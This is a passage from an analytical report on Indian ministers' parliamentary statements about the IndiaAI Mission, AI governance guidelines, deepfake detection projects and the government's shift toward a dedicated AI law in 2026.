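In July 2026 Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the government had identified 20 proposals for Indian models, "comprising 12 LLMs and 8 SLMs" (large and small language models), as quoted in ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). According to ANI, Prasada described the 12 in an answer two weeks later as Large Multimodal Models (LMMs), which handle more than one kind of material, such as text, speech and images.

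The mission's official name for the group is "multimodal". Prasada used the term in December 2024, and the ministry used it again when it gave the Standing Committee the names of the 12 selected developers. It also fits the group better than "language model", which poorly describes two of the notable models Vaishnaw listed, a speech-to-speech model from Gnani.AI and a video generator from Avataar AI. However, the name doesn't prove that each of the 12 is multimodal, and the mission's written target allows for all three types.

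The ministers were counting proposals, whichever word they used. Some have produced models that people can use, including BharatGen's multilingual models and two from Sarvam, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The developers keep the intellectual property. The mission aimed for at least 15 to 20 models, and it has selected enough projects to reach that target if they all produce one.

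### Applications, labs and fellowships

Prasada said in a December 2025 answer that the mission had approved 30 AI applications (Bose 2025, *From cybersecurity to cancer care*). By August 2026 he was reporting that 11 hackathons and challenges had produced 62 prototypes and 20 solutions deployed in public institutions. Vaishnaw had counted 12 such contests in July.

Twenty deployments would be a good result against a target of 25 applied projects for the whole mission, but "deployed" may overstate their progress. Vikaspedia's *IndiaAI Mission strengthens AI driven governance through collaboration and innovation* describes two uses at the commission that recruits India's senior civil servants. Deployment had "commenced" for a tool that checks candidates' photographs for duplicates, and was still under way for one that extracts information from documents. Webindia123's *Centre has approved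 58 AI Centres of Excellence* (2026) reports that Prasada cited 762 "use cases" across 62 ministries in July, but the mission had only identified these.

The gap is wider for training. In March 2026, according to IANS, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government "is supporting" 500 PhD scholars, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates. Those numbers are identical to the mission's targets. In July Vaishnaw said 686 fellowships had been awarded so far, about 5% of the 13,500 total. He also said 27 training labs were open and 188 more were in preparation. A week later Prasada said 543 labs had been approved. The ministry's target for 2025-26 alone had been 120 labs.

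### The Stanford ranking

Many of these answers cite Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy ranking. In March 2025 Prasada said India ranked in the top four, along with the United States, China and the United Kingdom. Vaishnaw had cited the same placing a month earlier. In August 2026 Prasada said India was third, citing the November 2025 edition.

The ranking combines 42 indicators of a country's AI activity, in areas such as research, investment, education, infrastructure and policy, into one weighted score. Indicators that count totals, such as papers or workers, favour a country as large as India. A high rank is therefore reasonable evidence of a big and active AI sector. It is very weak evidence about the IndiaAI Mission, which had spent under Rs 20 crore by March 2025. The ranking also doesn't measure how good a country's best models are or how close the country is to those ranked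 above it.

The ministry also gave the Standing Committee less flattering rankings, with India 10th in the Tortoise Global AI Index, 21st in a ranking of governments' readiness for AI, and 36th in a United Nations index of readiness for new technologies. These rankings don't contradict Stanford's because they measure different things, but according to reports of his August answer, Prasada mentioned only Stanford's.

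### Safe and Trusted AI

The pillar for responsible AI has the smallest allocation, Rs 20.46 crore, or 0.2% of the outlay. It supports research projects and guidelines, and includes the IndiaAI Safety Institute. In December 2024, Prasada listed the first eight projects, including one at IIT Jodhpur on making models "unlearn" material, one at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur on bias in health systems, and ParakhAI, an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms.

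A second call for proposals in early 2025 added deepfake detection and watermarking to the themes, and by December 2025 the pillar had 13 projects. IANS described all 13 as deepfake-detection projects when it reported Prasada's answer of July 2026. That is probably a mistake, because the first eight were about other subjects. The report names three that do concern detection:

- Saakshya, from IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras, is a "multi-agent" system, meaning that several AI components share the work of judging whether something is a deepfake.
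- AI Vishleshak aims to improve the detection of forged audio and video.
- IIT Kharagpur's project tries to recognise a faked voice in real time, which could help during a fraudulent phone call.

IANS gives no test results for any of them. The most useful results would show how many fakes each tool misses, how often it flags genuine recordings, and how well it detects fakes from a generator it was not trained on. These results matter more now that the February 2026 amendment requires large platforms to run technical checks of this kind. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts would mislabel 10,000 of every million genuine posts.

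## What has Prasada said about regulating AI itself?

The February 2026 amendment covers AI-made content, not AI systems that refuse people loans, rank job applicants or help hackers break into a power company's network. Prasada's clearest statement on regulating such systems is his 19 December 2025 reply to the Rajya Sabha, six weeks after MeitY released its AI Governance Guidelines. He said that the Guidelines do not allow "unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems", and that India did not yet need a general AI law. Ten months later, Vaishnaw said that India now needed one because of AI's risks.

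### The argument of December 2025

The Guidelines are a non-binding national framework. According to JSA's *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's summary, MeitY set up a committee in July 2025 to draft them and based their seven principles, or "sutras", on a Reserve Bank of India report. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) lists the sutras as trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Its recommendations fall under six headings, including risk mitigation, accountability and institutions.

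At the launch of the guidelines, the government's Principal Scientific Adviser, Ajay Kumar Sood, presented "Do No Harm" as the core principle, according to the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025). That is in tension with "innovation over restraint". A regulator unsure whether a hospital's diagnostic tool is safe could cite "Do No Harm" to hold it back or "innovation over restraint" to allow it.

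Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025) sets out Prasada's December argument. AI can cause discrimination, exclusion and decisions nobody can explain, so the Guidelines take a risk-based approach, which sectoral regulators enforce within their existing powers. The Guidelines introduce no "new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals, or new oversight bodies" and rely instead on the Information Technology Act, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and each sector's rules. Prasada argued that a "horizontal" AI law, meaning one Act for every industry, was "not required at this stage".

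There is a decent case for this. The central bank knows more about lending than a new AI authority would, and an Act drafted in 2025 might have been a poor fit for the models of 2026. But the argument depends on whether existing law can stop a dangerous system.

### What would stop a high-risk deployment?

The Guidelines would not do so on their own. Prasada described them as "principle-based and not prescriptive", and they give nobody a new legal power to approve or refuse a system before a company starts using it. The phrase "do not allow" is therefore too strong. His February 2026 statement to the Lok Sabha that the Guidelines recommend proportionate safeguards for high-risk uses is more accurate.

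Any restraint has to come from other laws, which limit AI more in some industries than in others. If a bank's model turned down borrowers from certain districts, the Reserve Bank could use its existing powers over banks. If an employer's software rejected job applicants from those districts, no sector regulator would obviously be responsible. An applicant who suspected bias might have to go to court without knowing how the software worked.

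Data protection law could fill part of this gap, but its main duties were not yet in force. On 3 December 2025 Vishnu Dayal Ram, a member of the Lok Sabha, asked whether any independent bodies audited AI systems that process personal data. Prasada named none in his reply, published as MeitY's *Accountability and Audit Mechanisms for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He said that the 2023 data protection Act requires every "Significant Data Fiduciary", an organisation whose data processing carries particular risks, to appoint an independent data auditor. That auditor checks compliance with the Act. A lender that uses data lawfully could pass the audit even if its model produces unfair decisions.

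Prasada also told Ram that rules from 2011 would govern sensitive personal data until the Act's obligations took effect. So when he listed the Act two weeks later among the laws that support the Guidelines, he was partly relying on duties that companies did not yet have.

The Guidelines also recommend a review of existing law to find gaps on liability, data protection, copyright and the misuse of generative AI, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). JSA also notes a proposal to grade liability by a company's function and the level of risk. That would help decide who pays after a system has caused harm, but it wouldn't block the system beforehand.

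### Bias, explanations and the Safety Institute

On 11 February 2026, Daggubati Purandeswari asked Prasada what the government was doing about algorithmic bias, including through audits and "explainable" AI, whose decisions people can trace and understand. She also asked whether the government had a mechanism to regularly evaluate AI's social and economic effects and, if not, why not.

Prasada answered all five parts of her question together. In MeitY's Hindi text of the reply, he pointed to the 13 Safe and Trusted AI projects. They include tools from IIIT Delhi for testing whether a model is fair, and work by DIAT Pune and a private company on explainable AI for security, according to MeitY's *Voluntary Guidelines and Ethical Standards for Organisations Involved in AI* (2024). Prasada mentioned no requirement for anyone to use what these projects produce, and he did not say whether the regular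 evaluation existed. He also reported that more than 2.62 million people had registered on a government skills portal.

In the same reply he said the Guidelines propose a governance group, an expert committee and an AI Safety Institute to guide oversight, standards and safety research. Eight weeks earlier, in December, he had said they introduce no new oversight bodies. The two answers are compatible only if the December answer depended on the word "statutory", so that the proposed bodies can advise but have no legal power over companies. That is probably what he meant. Still, the December answer gave a different impression from the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer published four days after the February reply, which presented the three bodies as "new national institutions".

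The Safety Institute is the most important of the three for high-risk systems, since it could test them. The IndiaAI Mission had already included it in the Safe and Trusted AI pillar, yet Prasada listed it among the bodies to be set up. In February he gave no budget, staffing or start date, and did not say whether companies would have to let it examine their models. Without a right of access, the institute could test only openly available models and those that companies chose to share. If a model failed its tests, the institute would need another authority to block its use.

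### Cyber threats that use AI

Prasada's Lok Sabha reply of 30 July 2026 on cyber risk was much more specific about how AI causes harm than his December answer on the Guidelines. He said AI could automate attackers' search for targets, speed up their use of software flaws, and help them steal passwords and write convincing scam messages in many languages. According to Webindia123, he warned that these abilities "lower attack costs" and make phishing and impersonation harder to detect.

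Most of the measures he listed involve CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. It uses AI to detect malicious web domains and phishing, and in April it issued an advisory on attacks that use frontier AI (the most advanced models). In June and July it ran 10 exercises on the same threat for 1,470 people. They came from 345 organisations, including power, telecom, banking and health bodies, with an average of about four people from each.

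Prasada also cited CERT-In guidelines of June 2026 that require equipment makers and technology providers to test their products with AI, monitor them continuously and patch flaws. These guidelines are closer to regulation than the research projects. But none of the measures in the report sets conditions for releasing a model that can find and exploit such flaws. Starting with defence makes sense, because many of the leading developers are foreign and India has limited power over what they release abroad. But this approach leaves open what India would require of a company that offers such a model to Indian customers.

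### The standing committee's report

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) to Parliament on 30 March 2026. The committee, which has members from both houses and is chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the BJP, had questioned MeitY officials at five sittings since January 2025. The report's opening chapters repeat much of the ministry's language, including "kinetic enabler", a term Chandrasekhar used for AI in 2024.

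The committee's recommendations went further than Prasada had. According to *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (Toppo, 2026), a summary for PRS Legislative Research, the committee asked the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI and age restrictions for certain platforms. It also raised problems that Prasada's December answer had left out, such as dependence on outside suppliers and the concentration of the market in a few companies. It noted that the government was already preparing a Digital India Act, which would provide a new legal framework for AI issues; if so, "not required at this stage" was an incomplete description of the government's plans.

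The disagreement is smaller than it appears. "Exploring possibility" is a mild request, which the government does not have to accept. The committee was also mainly concerned with misuse, such as deepfakes, fraud and surveillance. A law against misuse could punish a fraudster who clones someone's voice without covering a bank that relies on a biased model in good faith.

One recommendation urged the ministry to speed up its draft amendments to the IT Rules on AI, but the February amendment had already been in force for over five weeks when the recommendation appeared. The committee had last heard from officials on 27 January, before the ministry notified the final rules, and probably did not update its text.

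### How the position on an AI law moved

In December 2024 neither minister would say whether India planned an AI law. Rajeev Shukla asked Vaishnaw directly, who pointed in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024) to existing rules and an advisory group on an "India-specific regulatory AI framework". Two weeks later Jaggesh, another member of the Rajya Sabha, asked Prasada whether a law was still some time away and when voluntary guidelines would appear. Prasada said the government wanted to encourage companies to follow good practices voluntarily and that Nasscom was preparing guidelines with the industry, but he gave no date. His December 2025 answer was clearer because it gave a position on the law itself.

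By the summer of 2026 the ministry was moving away from that position. Vaishnaw said in a June interview that the existing IT law was much older than the AI boom and that India might need a new legal framework. The same month, Anshu (2026) wrote in a Hindi report for Business Standard that a bill might reach Parliament before the end of the year. On 3 July S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026).

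Krishnan later gave part of his reasoning, saying that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now regulating access to certain frontier models. He wanted "a well-calibrated set of rules" that would not stifle innovation, and warned that designing them would take time, according to Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). On 22 July, another Hindi report in Business Standard, Ojha's *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी* (2026), said the planned law might impose a risk framework on companies launching AI services, and that safe harbour was under review.

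A week later, Prasada answered the question about chatbots and safe harbour from Manish Tewari, the Lok Sabha member for Chandigarh. He no longer ruled out a law, and ANI reported that his reply left room for new measures "if considered necessary". Prasada told Tewari less than Krishnan had told reporters nearly four weeks earlier. His caution is understandable, because written answers generally state settled policy and the government had not settled on a bill. But it also meant that anyone following only his answers would have noticed the change late.

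Vaishnaw made the change explicit on 8 October, when he promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, focused on safety and deepfakes. The paper would be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which combines legal duties with technical tools, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). IANS quoted him as saying "I will request the department to come out with" such a paper, which suggests that officials may not have had a draft ready. That would make a month very optimistic.

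On 23 October Prasada said that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). By then the timetable for the consultation had changed to "the coming weeks". He named banking, insurance and manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but did not set out duties for them.

The month ended on 8 November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models. Models did advance quickly that autumn, and officials could reasonably want to rewrite an outdated section, but this is a weak reason for not consulting at all. Officials can ask questions in a consultation paper without having to settle them, and models will probably have changed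 again by the time the next draft is ready.

Prasada does not appear to have commented publicly on the paper. He had no regular occasion to do so in Parliament, which had not held a Question Hour since Vaishnaw made the promise.

### Copyright

Work on AI and copyright falls under Prasada's other ministry, Commerce and Industry, and is also late. A government committee completed its first working paper on the subject in December 2025 and said a second would follow in two months. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the committee had still not prepared the second paper by early October, more than seven months after the February deadline.
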